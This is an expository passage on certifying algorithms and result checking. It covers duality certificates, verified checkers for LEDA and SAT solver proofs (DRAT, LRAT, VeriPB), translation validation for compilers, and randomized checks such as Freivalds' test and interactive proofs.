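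### Proving that no better answer exists

Optimisation programs look for the best of many possible answers, and the difficult part of their postcondition is that no better answer exists. Linear programs have had a certificate for this since the 1950s. A linear program asks for the largest value of a sum such as 3x + 2y under constraints of the same form. Here x and y are simply two numbers to choose:

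maximise 3x + 2y subject to x + y ≤ 4, x + 3y ≤ 6, and x, y ≥ 0.

Suppose a program returns (4, 0). It meets the constraints, since 4 ≤ 4 and 4 ≤ 6, and its value is 12. To prove that no other choice has a higher value, we can multiply the first constraint by 3, which gives 3x + 3y ≤ 12. Since y is not negative, 3x + 2y ≤ 3x + 3y ≤ 12. The certificate is the pair of multipliers for the two constraints, here (3, 0).

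Finding the best multipliers is a linear program of its own, which mathematicians call the dual. If u multiplies the first constraint and v the second, adding the results gives

(u + v)x + (u + 3v)y ≤ 4u + 6v.

The right-hand side limits 3x + 2y if the coefficient of x on the left is at least 3 and that of y is at least 2. The dual is therefore to

minimise 4u + 6v subject to u + v ≥ 3, u + 3v ≥ 2, and u, v ≥ 0.

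The multipliers (3, 0) meet these constraints and give a limit of 12, which equals the value of the proposed answer. The multipliers (2, 1) are also allowed, but they prove only that the maximum is at most 14. If the program had returned (3, 1), whose value is 11, it could not have produced a certificate, because all allowed multipliers give a limit of at least 12.

The same argument works for any number of variables. Write the problem as maximising cᵀx subject to Ax ≤ b and x ≥ 0, where A is a table of coefficients and b, c and x are lists of numbers. The dual is to minimise yᵀb subject to yᵀA ≥ cᵀ and y ≥ 0. For any x and y that meet their constraints,

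cᵀx ≤ yᵀAx ≤ yᵀb.

If the two ends are equal, both solutions are optimal. The checker only has to test the constraints and compare two values. A harder theorem, strong duality, guarantees that such a pair exists whenever both problems have solutions that meet their constraints. Users don't need the theorem to trust a pair they are given.

In practice, solvers use rounded arithmetic, so the two values may disagree in the last digits. McConnell and colleagues describe a solution in which the solver also reports a basis, which identifies the variables and constraints that determine its answer (x and the first constraint in the example). The checker uses the basis to compute x = 4 and u = 3 in exact fractions, then tests the constraints on those values. Only the check needs exact arithmetic, which is slow.

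Most of LEDA's checkers for networks and matchings rely on duality. A matching is a set of edges in which no two share a vertex. *An Introduction to Certifying Algorithms* (Alkassar, Böhme and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of a dating service that wants to arrange as many dates as possible. Clients are vertices, possible couples are edges, and nobody gets more than one date.

To certify that a matching is as large as possible, the program labels each vertex with a whole number. Every edge of the graph must either touch a vertex labelled 1 or join two vertices with the same label, which must be 2 or more. Let nᵢ be the number of vertices labelled i. A matching can contain at most n₁ edges that touch a vertex labelled 1, because its edges never share a vertex. For each higher label i, it can contain at most nᵢ/2 edges, rounded down, that join two vertices labelled i, because each edge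 uses two of them. The sum of these limits is an upper limit on the size of any matching, so a matching that reaches it is as large as possible.

Suppose four clients stand in a row, a–b–c–d, and only neighbours can date. If b and c are labelled 1 and a and d are labelled 0, the limit is two couples, and pairing a with b and c with d reaches it. Edmonds proved in 1965 that a suitable labelling always exists. Proving this is much harder than seeing why such a labelling shows that the answer is correct. LEDA's matching program has 280 lines, and its checker has 26.

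### Three kinds of certifying algorithm

So far, every input has satisfied the precondition. To handle inputs that don't, McConnell and colleagues let the program return a special output, ⊥, with a certificate that the input violates the precondition. They distinguish three kinds of algorithm by when the program must stop and what its certificate proves when the output is not ⊥.

| Kind | Must stop on | What the certificate proves about an output other than ⊥ |
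|---|---|---|
| Strongly certifying | every input | The postcondition is true |
| Ordinarily certifying | every input | The precondition is false or the postcondition is true, without saying which |
| Weakly certifying | every input that satisfies the precondition | The same as for ordinarily certifying |

Their example of a strongly certifying algorithm colours the vertices of a planar graph with five colours so that neighbours differ. Given any graph, it returns either such a colouring or a proof that the graph is not planar. It doesn't decide whether the graph is planar. If the input is K5, for instance, it gives each vertex its own colour, which is a valid colouring even though K5 is not planar and so violates the precondition.

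Binary search is ordinarily certifying. When it reports that a number z is absent from an array A, its certificate is a position i with A(i) < z < A(i + 1), which proves that z is absent if A is in increasing order. The earlier search for 7 in the unordered array (7, 2, 9) would return position 2, since 2 < 7 < 9. This proves only that the array is out of order or 7 is absent. The certificate is valid because the array is out of order, but a user who doesn't know whether the array is in order can't conclude that 7 is absent.

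An example of a weakly certifying algorithm is a program that takes a logical formula and tries random combinations of true and false for its variables until the formula is true. The precondition is that some combination makes the formula true, and the combination the program finds is the certificate. If there is no such combination, the program runs forever. When every input satisfies a program's precondition, the three kinds of certifying algorithm are the same.

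### Certificates from correctness proofs

McConnell and colleagues proved that every deterministic program can be made weakly certifying with at most a constant-factor increase in running time, provided that a formal proof of its correctness is available. The new program runs the old one on x and returns the same answer y. Its certificate has three parts:

- the text of the old program;
- the proof that this program meets its specification;
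- a record of its run on x.

The checker uses a proof checker to confirm the proof, and an interpreter to confirm that the record is a real run of that program on x, ending in y. If both checks succeed, y is the output of a correct program, so it satisfies the specification whenever x satisfies the precondition. A record of the run was useless as a certificate earlier because nothing showed that the program was correct, but here the proof does.

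But people turn to certificates mainly when they have no such proof. Anyone who has one can already trust the program, apart from faults in the compiler or the hardware. The checker also has to retrace the whole run, so it saves no time. McConnell and colleagues admit that the construction is not practical. They had set out to prove the opposite of the theorem, and they take it as encouragement to keep looking for natural certificates.

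The theorem does not guarantee a certificate simpler than the program.

Linear-time algorithms can test whether a graph stays connected after the removal of any two vertices, but when McConnell and colleagues published their survey in 2010, the best certifying algorithm for this problem took quadratic time. For some other problems, nobody knows of any short certificates. Still, they counted more than 100 certifying algorithms, including ones for most problems in an introductory algorithms course.

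The theorem is false without the word "weakly". Suppose the task is to run a given program s on a given input x, with the precondition that s eventually stops on x. An algorithm can do this by running s. An ordinarily certifying algorithm H for this task would have to stop on every input, and return the right result whenever s stops. Let P be a program that takes a program text s, runs H on s with s as its own input, and returns something different from H's result. P always stops, because H does. So when H is given P with P's own text as input, it must return what P returns. But P returns something different from H's result, so H can't exist.

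### Proving the checkers correct

A user of certificates still has to trust the checker. LEDA's developers originally argued that their checkers were so simple that anyone could see they were correct. But V may not imply ψ, or the checker may not compute V.

Shortest paths show how the implication can fail. Suppose a program claims to have found the distance D(v) from a starting point s to every vertex v of a road network with one-way roads. A plausible V has three conditions:

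- D(s) = 0;
- no road offers a shortcut, so D(v) ≤ D(u) + c for every road of length c from u to v;
- every v other than s has a road leading into it for which D(v) = D(u) + c.

These conditions prove the distances correct if all lengths are positive, but not if some are 0. Suppose a road of length 1 leads from s to u, and roads of length 0 lead from u to v and from v back to u. The claim that all distances are 0 passes every test, because the road from v justifies the distance to u and the road from u justifies the distance to v, but the true distance to both is 1. McConnell and colleagues rule this out by also numbering the vertices and requiring the number to increase along every zero-length road that justifies a distance.

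Around 2000, Mehlhorn and Harald Ganzinger tried to verify LEDA's checkers formally and failed. About ten years later, a larger group succeeded for some of them. Alkassar, Böhme and colleagues (2013), in *A Framework for the Verification of Certifying Computations*, divided the work between two tools. They used VCC, an automatic verifier for C programs, to prove that the checker always stops if the precondition is true, and accepts exactly when V is true. They had to annotate the code with conditions that remain true throughout each loop. They then proved that V implies ψ in Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant in which a person outlines a proof and the software fills in and checks the steps.

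| Checker | Lines of C | Lines of annotation | Lines of Isabelle proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connected graphs | 61 | 162 | 265 |
| Shortest paths | 107 | 318 | 477 |
| Largest matching | 124 | 263 | 482 |

On average, each line of C needed 6.7 lines of annotation and proof, not counting definitions copied from one tool to the other. Building the framework and completing the first example took several months. Once the proofs existed, VCC could recheck its part in 10 seconds and Isabelle in under a minute.

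The work exposed a flaw in LEDA's published matching checker. The checker compared the number of edges in the matching with the limit, but it didn't test whether those edges belonged to the graph. Alkassar and colleagues noted in 2011 that it also didn't test whether they formed a matching. For the four clients in a row, it would have accepted a list containing a–b twice. Abdulaziz and colleagues write that its developers had apparently taken the missing condition for granted. Experts can overlook such a condition even in a 26-line program, so a checker's apparent simplicity is weak assurance that it is correct.

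The proofs apply to C versions that the researchers wrote by hand, while LEDA uses C++. They also depend on VCC, a fairly complex program. In *Verification of Certifying Computations through AutoCorres and Simpl*, Noschinski, Rizkallah and Mehlhorn removed that dependence by doing everything in Isabelle, where every proof has to pass through a small core of logical rules. They still had to trust a program that translates C into Isabelle, but it is much simpler than VCC.

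They verified the checker for non-planar graphs, one of the most complex in LEDA, in two versions of about 300 lines each. The first was in Simpl, a language close to textbook pseudo-code, and took 1,300 lines of proof. The C version took 3,200, plus 1,400 for a framework that later projects could reuse. Much of the extra work arose because C's integers have a maximum size, even though the checker does hardly any arithmetic. Rizkallah later needed only about 450 lines for program and proof together in *A Simpl Shortest Path Checker Verification*, partly because she used Simpl and partly because she built on an existing proof that V implies ψ.

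Noschinski and colleagues also found a weakness in the connectedness checker that VCC had already verified. Its certificate is a tree that links all the vertices, with each vertex's depth in the tree. The verified code stored these depths in a smaller number type than it used for the vertices. Some very large connected graphs therefore had no certificate that the checker could read, and it would have rejected the correct answer "connected". The earlier proof was still valid, because it showed only that the checker accepts exactly the valid certificates it can read, not that every correct answer has such a certificate.

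Mehlhorn recalls that each of LEDA's advanced algorithms took several person-months to implement, and that verifying a checker took less. On that basis, Noschinski and colleagues conjecture that verified checkers would at most double the work of building such a library. Verifying the algorithms themselves looked much harder. The group briefly considered it for LEDA's matching program and estimated that it would take several person-years. By 2019, Abdulaziz had largely completed an Isabelle proof of the underlying matching algorithm. But a correct algorithm can still be implemented incorrectly, as happened with the Hopcroft and Tarjan planarity test, and a certificate would catch the resulting wrong answers.

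## Certificates from solvers and compilers

LEDA's certificates are short because they come from problems that fast algorithms can solve. For Boolean satisfiability, or SAT, a certificate can take up terabytes. A SAT solver takes a formula whose variables are each true or false and looks for an assignment of values that makes the formula true. Engineers and mathematicians translate other questions into such formulas. For example, an engineer might write one that can be made true exactly when some input makes a circuit misbehave.

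If the solver answers "yes", the assignment is the certificate, and the checker only has to substitute the values. The engineer hopes for a "no", but a "no" alone gives the checker nothing to inspect. Philipp (2026) points out in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* that a wrong "no" gives false assurance exactly where assurance matters. The solver therefore has to supply a proof. Each step of the proof is easy to check, but *Program Correctness through Self-Certification* notes that nobody can guarantee a short proof for every formula. Such a guarantee would imply that NP equals coNP, which few complexity theorists expect.

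### Checking a "no" on four clauses

Solvers usually work on a list of clauses. A clause joins variables or their negations with "or", and an assignment has to make every clause true. Here is a small formula that no assignment satisfies:

1. a or b
2. a or not b
3. not a or b
4. not a or not b

With two variables, we could try all four assignments and find that each breaks one clause, but 300 variables have more assignments than there are atoms in the observable universe. A proof instead adds clauses that follow from the earlier ones until it reaches the empty clause, which has no literals and so cannot be true. The checker tests each new clause by unit propagation. It sets every literal in the clause to false, then assigns the values this forces until some clause fails.

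- Clause 5 is "a". Suppose a is false. Then clause 1 forces b to be true, and clause 2 fails. So a must be true.
- Clause 6 is the empty clause, so there is nothing to suppose. Clause 5 makes a true, clause 3 forces b to be true, and clause 4 fails.

Any assignment that satisfied the four original clauses would also satisfy clauses 5 and 6. No assignment satisfies clause 6, so the formula has no solution.

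### DRAT and LRAT

Modern solvers derive clauses like these anyway. When the search runs into a contradiction, the solver records a clause that rules out the combination of values that caused it. Writing a basic proof therefore takes little more than saving these clauses to a file. The solver also records when it deletes a clause so that the checker can drop it too. The checker can do this safely because deleting clauses can't make a satisfiable formula unsatisfiable.

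The DRAT format also allows clauses that do not follow from the formula, provided that adding them cannot make a solvable formula unsolvable. *CaDiCaL 3.0* (Pollitt, Fleury and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with four clauses: (a or b), (b or c), (c or d) and (d or a). Together they require that a and c are both true or that b and d are both true. A solver can introduce a new variable n and write (n or a), (n or c), (not n or b) and (not n or d) instead. The number of clauses stays the same here, but with ten variables on each side it falls from 100 to 20. The clause (n or a) can't follow from a formula that doesn't contain n, but any solution to the old formula also satisfies the new one if n is given a suitable value.

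The general rule concerns a new clause C that contains a literal l, which is a variable or its negation. The solver may add C if, for every existing clause D that contains the opposite of l, unit propagation confirms that the existing clauses imply the clause made of C and the rest of D. Adding C then cannot make a satisfiable formula unsatisfiable. If an assignment satisfies all the existing clauses but not C, flipping the value of l makes C true. The flip can make an existing clause D false only if D contains the opposite of l. But before the flip the combined clause was true and C was false, so some literal in the rest of D was true. The flip doesn't change that literal, so D stays true.

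A DRAT proof lists the clauses without showing how each one follows, so the checker has to search for the clauses to propagate. LRAT numbers the clauses and adds hints that list which ones to propagate, in order. In the example, clause 5 has the hint "1, 2" and clause 6 has "5, 3, 4". Pollitt and colleagues found that LRAT checking was almost instant, whereas checking a DRAT proof could take more than 100 times as long as solving the problem.

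A checker does not search, so it is small enough to verify formally, and several groups have verified one. Pollitt and colleagues measured how much time certification adds on the 400 problems from the 2025 SAT Competition, with a limit of 5,000 seconds. The times for certified runs include writing and checking the proof.

| Solver and proof format | "No" answers without proofs | With an unverified checker | With a verified checker |
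|---|---|---|---|
| CaDiCaL 3.0 (LRAT) | 170 | 166 | 166 |
| Kissat (DRAT) | 168 | 146 | 146 |

CaDiCaL lost only four answers to certification, while Kissat lost 22. Neither solver lost any more answers when a verified checker was used instead of an unverified one. For a certified answer, users no longer need to trust any of CaDiCaL's 64,000 lines of C++.

AI systems can now build the checkers too. Philipp had AI agents, mostly running on Claude Opus 5.5, write an LRAT checker in Rust and prove it sound with the verifier Verus. It accepted all 206 proofs in a test collection, the largest of which was 4.6 GB. On a smaller set, it was about eight times as fast as cake_lpr, an established verified checker. However, cake_lpr's guarantee extends to its machine code, while Philipp's checker relies on the Rust compiler being correct.

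### Competition rules and solver bugs

The annual SAT Competition helped make proofs a normal part of solving. According to the competition's *Certified UNSAT* (2014), special tracks required proofs in 2013, and DRAT became the only supported format in 2014. By 2026, every solver in the Main track had to give an assignment for a "yes" and a proof for a "no". A wrong answer or certificate leads to disqualification under the competition's *Mandatory participation requirements for SAT solvers*.

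Checking can be slow, so the organisers of SAT Competition 2025 gave solvers 5,000 seconds and checkers 45,000, as Codel, Fazekas and colleagues (2025) report in *The Results of SAT Competition 2025*. If the checker ran out of time, the problem counted as unsolved. A developer whose new technique can't yet produce proofs may enter the Experimental track, but according to SAT Competition's *Competition Tracks*, such a solver must beat one of the top three in the Main track to win an award. The same rules apply to AI-generated solvers, which compete for separate prizes.

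The related PB Competition shows the risk of accepting answers without proofs. It covers pseudo-Boolean problems, which use linear inequalities over variables that are 0 or 1. On the results page *PB'26 competition WBO*, the organisers warn that an unsatisfiable answer "is not reliable" because they only check whether another solver found a solution. If a solution exists but every solver misses it, the wrong answer stands.

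Such errors occur in widely used solvers. Philipp compared several with independent solvers, exhaustive search and the verified checkers. One problem given to z3, a solver that also handles arithmetic and sets, was to find a set B drawn from {0, 1, 2, 3} that contains 0 and whose union with itself has four elements. The set {0, 1, 2, 3} is a solution, but z3 reported that there was none. Another solver, clasp, which works on rules somewhat like Prolog's, reported no solution for a program that had two. In another case it reported a cost of (1, 2) as optimal when (1, −2) was possible. Its maintainers fixed the reported defects within three days.

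### Very large proofs

The best-known large proof concerns Pythagorean triples, such as 3, 4 and 5, for which a² + b² = c². *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer* (Heule, Kullmann and Marek, 2016) showed that every way of colouring the whole numbers from 1 to 7,825 red and blue gives some triple a single colour. The problem is written as a formula with one variable per number, true for red and false for blue. Each triple adds two clauses, one requiring a red number and the other a blue one. The DRAT proof took up almost 200 terabytes.

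They published a 68-gigabyte certificate from which anyone can regenerate the full proof. This is possible because they had split the problem into many cases, each fixing some of the colours, and a solver can redo the cases separately. The certificate saves space but takes more computing time to use. According to *Tournaments not inducible by five voters* (2026), it takes about 13,000 core-hours to regenerate the proof and 16,000 to check it.

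A formally verified recheck took even longer. *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016) reports that solving the million cases again took 508 CPU days, adding hints took 871 and checking the result took 2,608. The hints increased the proof's size to 389 terabytes, but the checker used at most 67 megabytes of memory because it could read the proof piece by piece.

A year later, *Schur Number Five* (Heule, 2017) presented a two-petabyte proof, about ten times as large as the original. It proves that any colouring of the whole numbers from 1 to 161 with five colours gives a, b and c the same colour for some a + b = c. The longest range that can avoid this is 1 to 160. A formally verified checker took about 36 CPU years on the proof, according to *SAT Solvers and Computer Algebra Systems* (2019).

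Researchers now often avoid storing such proofs. For *Tournaments not inducible by five voters*, a 2026 result about majority voting, a program checked each proof, computed a short fingerprint of the file, then deleted the file. Readers get only the fingerprints, so they have to trust that the check took place or run the solver again. *Verified Certificates via SAT and Computer Algebra Systems* (2025) covers two problems about unavoidable patterns in networks. It describes splitting difficult cases further until each proof fitted into 7 GiB, a size the DRAT checker could handle with 4 GiB of memory.

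Parallel solvers fill disks with proofs faster, and because their threads share the clauses they derive, a proof step in one thread may depend on a step in another. In *A Natively Parallel Proof Framework for Clause-Sharing SAT Solving* (Götz, Dörr and Schreiber, 2026), each thread writes its own proof file and marks the clauses it imported. Each file has its own checker, which provisionally accepts the imported clauses. The checker for the originating thread then confirms that each one appears in that thread's file. To prevent circular reasoning, in which one thread derives clause c from d and another derives d from c, the framework numbers all clauses and lets each step use only clauses with lower numbers than the one it derives.

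Solving a formula with just 273 variables on 3,072 cores took 258 seconds and produced a 2 TiB proof, which took another 127 seconds to check. Writing proofs slowed solving by 13% to 24%. For problems that took over a minute to solve, checking added an average of 11% to the time with 48 cores and 48% with 3,072 cores. The checker has not yet been formally verified.

If nobody needs to keep the proof, the checkers can run alongside the solver instead. Götz and colleagues report an overhead of roughly 21% for this real-time checking. A formally verified version now exists, which the research group SAtRes announced in *FMCAD'26* (2026).

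### Proofs about quantities

Some arguments that are short in ordinary mathematics become very long when written in clauses. Suppose three pigeons have to fit into two holes, with at most one pigeon per hole. Let x(i, j) be 1 if pigeon i sits in hole j and 0 otherwise. The sum of all these variables must be at least 3, because each pigeon needs a hole, and at most 2, because each hole takes at most one pigeon, which is a contradiction. The same argument works for n pigeons and n − 1 holes, but resolution, the basic way of combining clauses, needs a number of steps that grows exponentially with n.

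VeriPB is a proof format and checker for this kind of counting. Its basic steps add inequalities, multiply them by positive whole numbers, and divide them with rounding. For example, dividing 2x + 2y ≥ 3 by 2 gives x + y ≥ 1.5, which rounds up to x + y ≥ 2 because x and y are whole numbers. *PBLean* (2026) adds that these steps also handle parity constraints and symmetry well. Symmetry matters because a solver often skips cases that differ from an earlier one only in the names of the pigeons, and it must justify skipping them.

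The format also suits optimisation. To certify that the lowest possible cost is 12, the solver supplies a solution that costs 12, adds the constraint that the cost is at most 11, and derives a contradiction. For a linear program, a list of multipliers is enough to prove the lower bound, but when the variables must be 0 or 1, the proof may have to work through many cases.

*Certified Branch-and-Bound MaxSAT Solving (Extended Version)* (2025) reports the overhead of writing proofs for MaxSAT, where the aim is to satisfy as many clauses as possible. The solver solved 701 problems without writing proofs, but failed to solve six of them when it had to write proofs. The median slowdown was 19%, but a tenth of the problems took more than 4.61 times as long. Checking the proofs took so much longer that the researchers considered it impractical, though a faster checker was under development. VeriPB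 extends certificates to reasoning that clausal formats handle badly, but in this study its checking was not near-instant, as it is with LRAT.

### A valid proof of the wrong formula

A proof that a formula has no solution answers the original question only if the formula represents it correctly. The verified recheck of the Pythagorean proof was subject to this condition. If a faulty program had added clauses for 3, 4 and 6, which is not a Pythagorean triple, the formula might have been unsatisfiable only because of those clauses, and every checker would still have accepted the proof. If the program had omitted a triple, the "no" would still have been correct, because a problem that has no solution with fewer constraints has none with more. A wrong "yes" is easier to catch, since one can test the proposed colouring on the original question.

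Philipp found that Sundance, a solver for program verification, ignored instructions in its input to withdraw a temporary assumption. When only the withdrawn assumption caused a contradiction, Sundance wrongly answered "no" and supplied a proof. Philipp's verified LRAT checker accepted the proof, which was valid for the problem Sundance had actually solved. Philipp therefore argues that a checker must read the original input itself.

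The translation into a formula can also be proved correct. *PBLean* describes translations verified in the proof assistant Lean, so a certificate yields a theorem about the original problem. For planning problems, where a program looks for an optimal sequence of actions, *Pseudo-Boolean Proof Logging for Optimal Classical Planning* (2025) describes a verifier that confirms that the inequalities encode the original task.

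Some proofs deliberately include steps that the checker accepts without verifying. In *Orthogonal Latin Squares of Order Ten with Two Relations* (2025), the solver has to find every solution, so each time it finds one, it adds a clause excluding that solution and continues until none remain. Such a clause doesn't follow from the formula, and the proof marks it as a "trusted addition". The checker confirms that no solutions remain after these exclusions, but confirming that each exclusion was justified requires a separate check.

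### Translation validation for compilers

A compiler also translates one description into another, turning human-readable source code into instructions for a processor. The specification is that both versions produce the same outputs from the same inputs, though the compiler has more freedom where the source does something undefined, such as dividing by zero. GCC, a popular family of compilers, has more than 10 million lines of code, and an error in it may affect only a tiny share of a compiled program's inputs.

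*Proving the Wrong Program* (2026) gathers 88 such bugs from the Rust compiler and LLVM, the compiler framework it uses, each with a Rust program that triggers it. For each candidate LLVM bug, an AI agent built two compilers, identical except that only one contained the fix, then looked for a program that behaved differently under each. It succeeded for 60 of 124 candidates.

In translation validation, a checker compares the source and target after each compilation, so nobody has to prove that the compiler is always right. Samet developed methods for this in the 1970s, and other researchers rediscovered the idea in the 1990s. Suppose a loop in the source adds 4·i to a total s for each i from 0 to n − 1. Multiplication can be slow, so the compiler replaces 4·i with a variable t that starts at 0 and increases by 4 after each addition to s.

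The validator needs a correspondence between the two programs. Here, i, n and s have the same values in both, and t = 4·i. It then checks three things:

- The correspondence holds at the start, where i and t are both 0.
- If it holds before a pass, it holds after it. Both programs add the same amount to s, i becomes i + 1, and t becomes 4·i + 4, which is 4·(i + 1).
- Both loops stop at the same time, since they use the same i and n.

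The totals are therefore equal for every n. This guarantee covers every input to that one compiled program, but not the next program the compiler translates. Validators can use a solver to check the middle condition by searching for values that satisfy the correspondence before a pass and break it afterwards. If the solver shows that no such values exist, the condition holds, and that result can have its own certificate.

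Finding the correspondence is harder than checking it. No algorithm can decide in general whether two programs are equivalent, so a validator relies on heuristics and sometimes fails to verify a correct translation. For example, a compiler might replace a loop that adds 0 + 1 + … + (n − 1) with the formula n·(n − 1)/2. The target then has no loop to match the one in the source, so a validator that looks for matching steps may fail. It would succeed if it were given the fact that the total is i·(i − 1)/2 just before the loop adds i.

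In the late 1990s, Rinard proposed that the compiler should supply the correspondence, since it makes the changes. One validator can then check many transformations. Namjoshi and Zuck's example of a laborious proof, for a transformation in LLVM, also shows how much work this can save. The transformation renames variables so that each receives a value in only one place. For instance, "x = 1; x = x + 2" becomes "x1 = 1; x2 = x1 + 2".

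| | Verifying the transformation | Certifying each run |
|---|---|---|
| Code of the transformation | about 1,000 lines | about 1,000 lines |
| Additional work | about 10,000 lines of proof | 200 lines that produce the certificate |
| Time | more than a person-year | three person-weeks |

The 200 lines don't include the validator, though other transformations can use the same one. The verified transformation also avoids the risk that a validator will unexpectedly reject a user's compilation. Even so, certification saves enough effort to be attractive for a compiler whose code changes often, because a proof about the code may need repair after every change.

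Translation validation also works on the tools that verify programs. Verus translates a program and its specification into logical queries for z3. Philipp's validator recomputes the last step of this translation and compares the result with the query sent to z3. Other checkers certify z3's answer. All 3,726 queries from 20 packages passed, and validating them took about as long as Verus's original verification. The packages were Philipp's own examples and checkers, so the success rate on other people's code could be lower.

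When a validator rejects a translation, the compiler may have made a mistake, the correspondence may be wrong, or the validator may be unable to verify a correct translation. A build system can continue without finding out which by discarding the optimised code and keeping the version from before that transformation, which may run more slowly.

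## Checks that use random numbers

Most of the checkers described so far need a certificate or a lot of computing time. A checker that uses random numbers sometimes needs neither, if the user accepts a tiny chance of error. The best-known example is a test for matrix multiplication that Rūsiņš Freivalds published in 1977.

Suppose a program multiplies two n × n tables of numbers, A and B, and returns C. The schoolbook method takes about n³ multiplications, and the faster methods still take well over n². Freivalds' test avoids recomputing the product:

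1. Choose a column r of n numbers, each 0 or 1 with equal probability.
2. Compute Br, and then A(Br).
3. Compute Cr, and accept C if the two results are equal.

A correct product always passes, because A(Br) = (AB)r. Multiplying a table by a column takes about n² steps, so for n = 1,000 the test takes about 3 million steps, while the schoolbook method takes a billion.

For example, let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but suppose the program returns 51 instead of 50. If r is (0, 1), A(Br) is (22, 50) and Cr is (22, 51), so the checker rejects. If r is (1, 0), both results are (19, 43), so the checker accepts the wrong answer. Two of the four possible columns expose the error.

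If C is wrong, at least half of the possible columns r expose the error. In that case, D = AB − C has a nonzero entry d, say in row i and column j. Row i of Dr is d·r(j) plus a sum that depends only on the other entries of r. Once those entries are chosen, the sum is a fixed number S, so row i of Dr is S if r(j) is 0 and S + d if r(j) is 1. These can't both be 0, so at least one of the two equally likely values of r(j) exposes the error.

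A wrong product therefore passes one run with probability at most 1/2, and passes 20 independent runs with probability at most 1 in 1,048,576. This limit is called the soundness error. It comes from the checker's coin flips, so it holds for every wrong C, however rare or deliberate the error. The estimate that a million tests would probably miss the Pentium fault, by contrast, assumed random inputs. The limit holds only if the program has no access to r before it returns C. A program that could see in advance that r would be (1, 0) could return the wrong table above and pass the check.

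### Asking the program more questions

Blum and Kannan extended the use of randomness to problems with no such convenient equation. As McConnell and colleagues point out, they mainly wanted to check programs in their standard form, without requiring a certificate. Their checker can instead run the program P on other inputs and see whether the answers fit together. For an input x, it must meet two conditions:

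- If P is right on every input, the checker accepts P(x) with high probability.
- If P(x) is wrong, the checker rejects it with high probability, whatever P returns on other inputs.

If P(x) is right but P is wrong elsewhere, the checker may accept or reject.

Their best-known checker is for graph isomorphism. Two graphs G and H are isomorphic if renaming the vertices of G can turn it into H. A renaming is a certificate for "yes", but nobody knows a short certificate for "no" that works for all graphs.

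If P answers "yes", the checker uses P to find the renaming.

1. Mark a vertex of G by attaching a large cluster of new vertices to it. Mark a vertex of H in the same way, and ask P whether the marked graphs are isomorphic. If P answers "no", try another vertex of H.
2. When P answers "yes", pair the two vertices and leave the marks in place. Continue with the next vertex of G, using a cluster of a different size.
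3. Once every vertex has a partner, test whether the pairing matches the edges of G with those of H. Accept if it does. Reject if it doesn't, or if P answered "no" for every possible partner of some vertex.

If P answers "no", the checker tests whether P can tell the graphs apart.

1. Flip a coin. On heads, make a copy of G with its vertices randomly renamed. On tails, do the same with H.
2. Ask P whether G and the copy are isomorphic. The answer should be "yes" after heads and "no" after tails. Reject if it isn't.
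3. Accept after 20 successful rounds.

If G and H are not isomorphic, a correct program passes every round. If they are isomorphic, randomly renamed copies of G and H have the same probability distribution. The copy then gives no information about the coin flip, so P gives the expected answer with probability 1/2. A wrong "no" therefore passes 20 rounds with probability less than one in a million.

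### Correcting a program that is usually right

When a checker rejects an answer, the user is left without one. For some functions, the same faulty program can still be used to find the right answer. *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs* (Warmbrand, 2003) explains how Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld did this for linear functions, which satisfy f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y).

One example is the remainder on division by 7, provided that sums of remainders also wrap around to 0 at 7. Suppose P computes this remainder for numbers from 0 to 6,999 and is wrong on at most a fifth of them. To find the remainder of 100, the self-corrector picks a random number, say 4,321, and subtracts it from 100. The result is negative, so it adds 7,000 to get 2,779. It then runs P on 4,321 and 2,779, gets 2 and 0, and adds them. The answer is 2, which is right because 100 = 14·7 + 2.

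Each of the two numbers, taken alone, is equally likely to be any number in the range. P is therefore wrong on at least one of them with probability at most 2/5, so the sum is right with probability at least 3/5. Repeating this with new random numbers and taking the most common answer makes an error as unlikely as the user wants. Running P on 100 repeatedly wouldn't help, because a program that is wrong on 100 may be wrong on it every time.

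The user still needs to know that P is right on most inputs. A self-tester estimates this without any known answers. It picks random x and y and counts how often P(x + y) differs from P(x) + P(y). A program that always returns 0 would pass this test, so the tester also checks that P(z + 1) equals P(z) + 1 for random z. Proving that a program is mostly right if it passes both tests takes much more work than proving that the corrector works.

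These checks require extra calls to P. Warmbrand's corrector for multiplying x by y and taking the remainder tolerates errors on up to 1/16 of the inputs. It splits both numbers, so each repetition takes four calls. By his formula, limiting the chance of a wrong result to one in a million takes 166 repetitions, or 664 calls, for a single multiplication. The tester takes more than 50,000 calls, but the user needs to run it only once for a given divisor, as long as P doesn't change.

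The time such checks take is a problem for software that has to respond quickly. Wasserman and Blum (1997), in *Software reliability via run-time result-checking*, proposed that running systems generate random numbers in advance, do part of the computation with them, and reuse the results in many checks. They applied this to linear transforms of real numbers, such as the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into frequencies.

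Random numbers save work in checking a transform y = Ax with a fixed n × n table A. Before the system starts, the checker chooses a row r of random numbers and computes s = rA, which takes about n² steps. Each later check compares r·y with s·x, which takes about 2n steps. Because of rounding, the two will rarely be exactly equal, so the checker has to allow a small difference, and an error smaller than that will pass. Because the checker reuses r, a particular error that escapes once will escape every time until somebody replaces r.

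### Interactive proofs

The check of a "no" for graph isomorphism doesn't depend on P being a program, because anyone who can reliably tell the two graphs apart could answer the questions. In an interactive proof, an untrusted prover answers a verifier's questions to convince it of a claim. This verifier checks one claim, unlike tools such as Dafny, which check proofs about programs. An honest prover can convince the verifier of any true claim, but even a very powerful prover has at most a small probability of convincing it of a false one.

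Interactive proofs probably work for more problems than short certificates do. Adi Shamir proved in the early 1990s that they exist for every problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if it takes an unreasonable amount of time. One such problem is showing that a formula has no solution. In the main technique, called sum-check, the checker replaces true and false with 1 and 0 and then asks about other values.

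For the formula "a or b", the polynomial g(a, b) = a + b − ab is 1 when the formula is true and 0 when it is false, so adding up its four values counts the solutions. There are three, but suppose a dishonest prover claims four. All arithmetic is modulo 101, so numbers start again from 0 at 101.

1. The verifier asks for the polynomial g(X, 0) + g(X, 1), which is really X + 1. Its values at 0 and 1 must add up to the claimed count. X + 1 gives 1 + 2 = 3, so the prover has to send something else, such as 2X + 1, which gives 1 + 3 = 4.
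2. The verifier picks a random number, say 5. The false polynomial gives 11 there, so the prover now has to defend the claim that g(5, 0) + g(5, 1) = 11. The true sum is 6.
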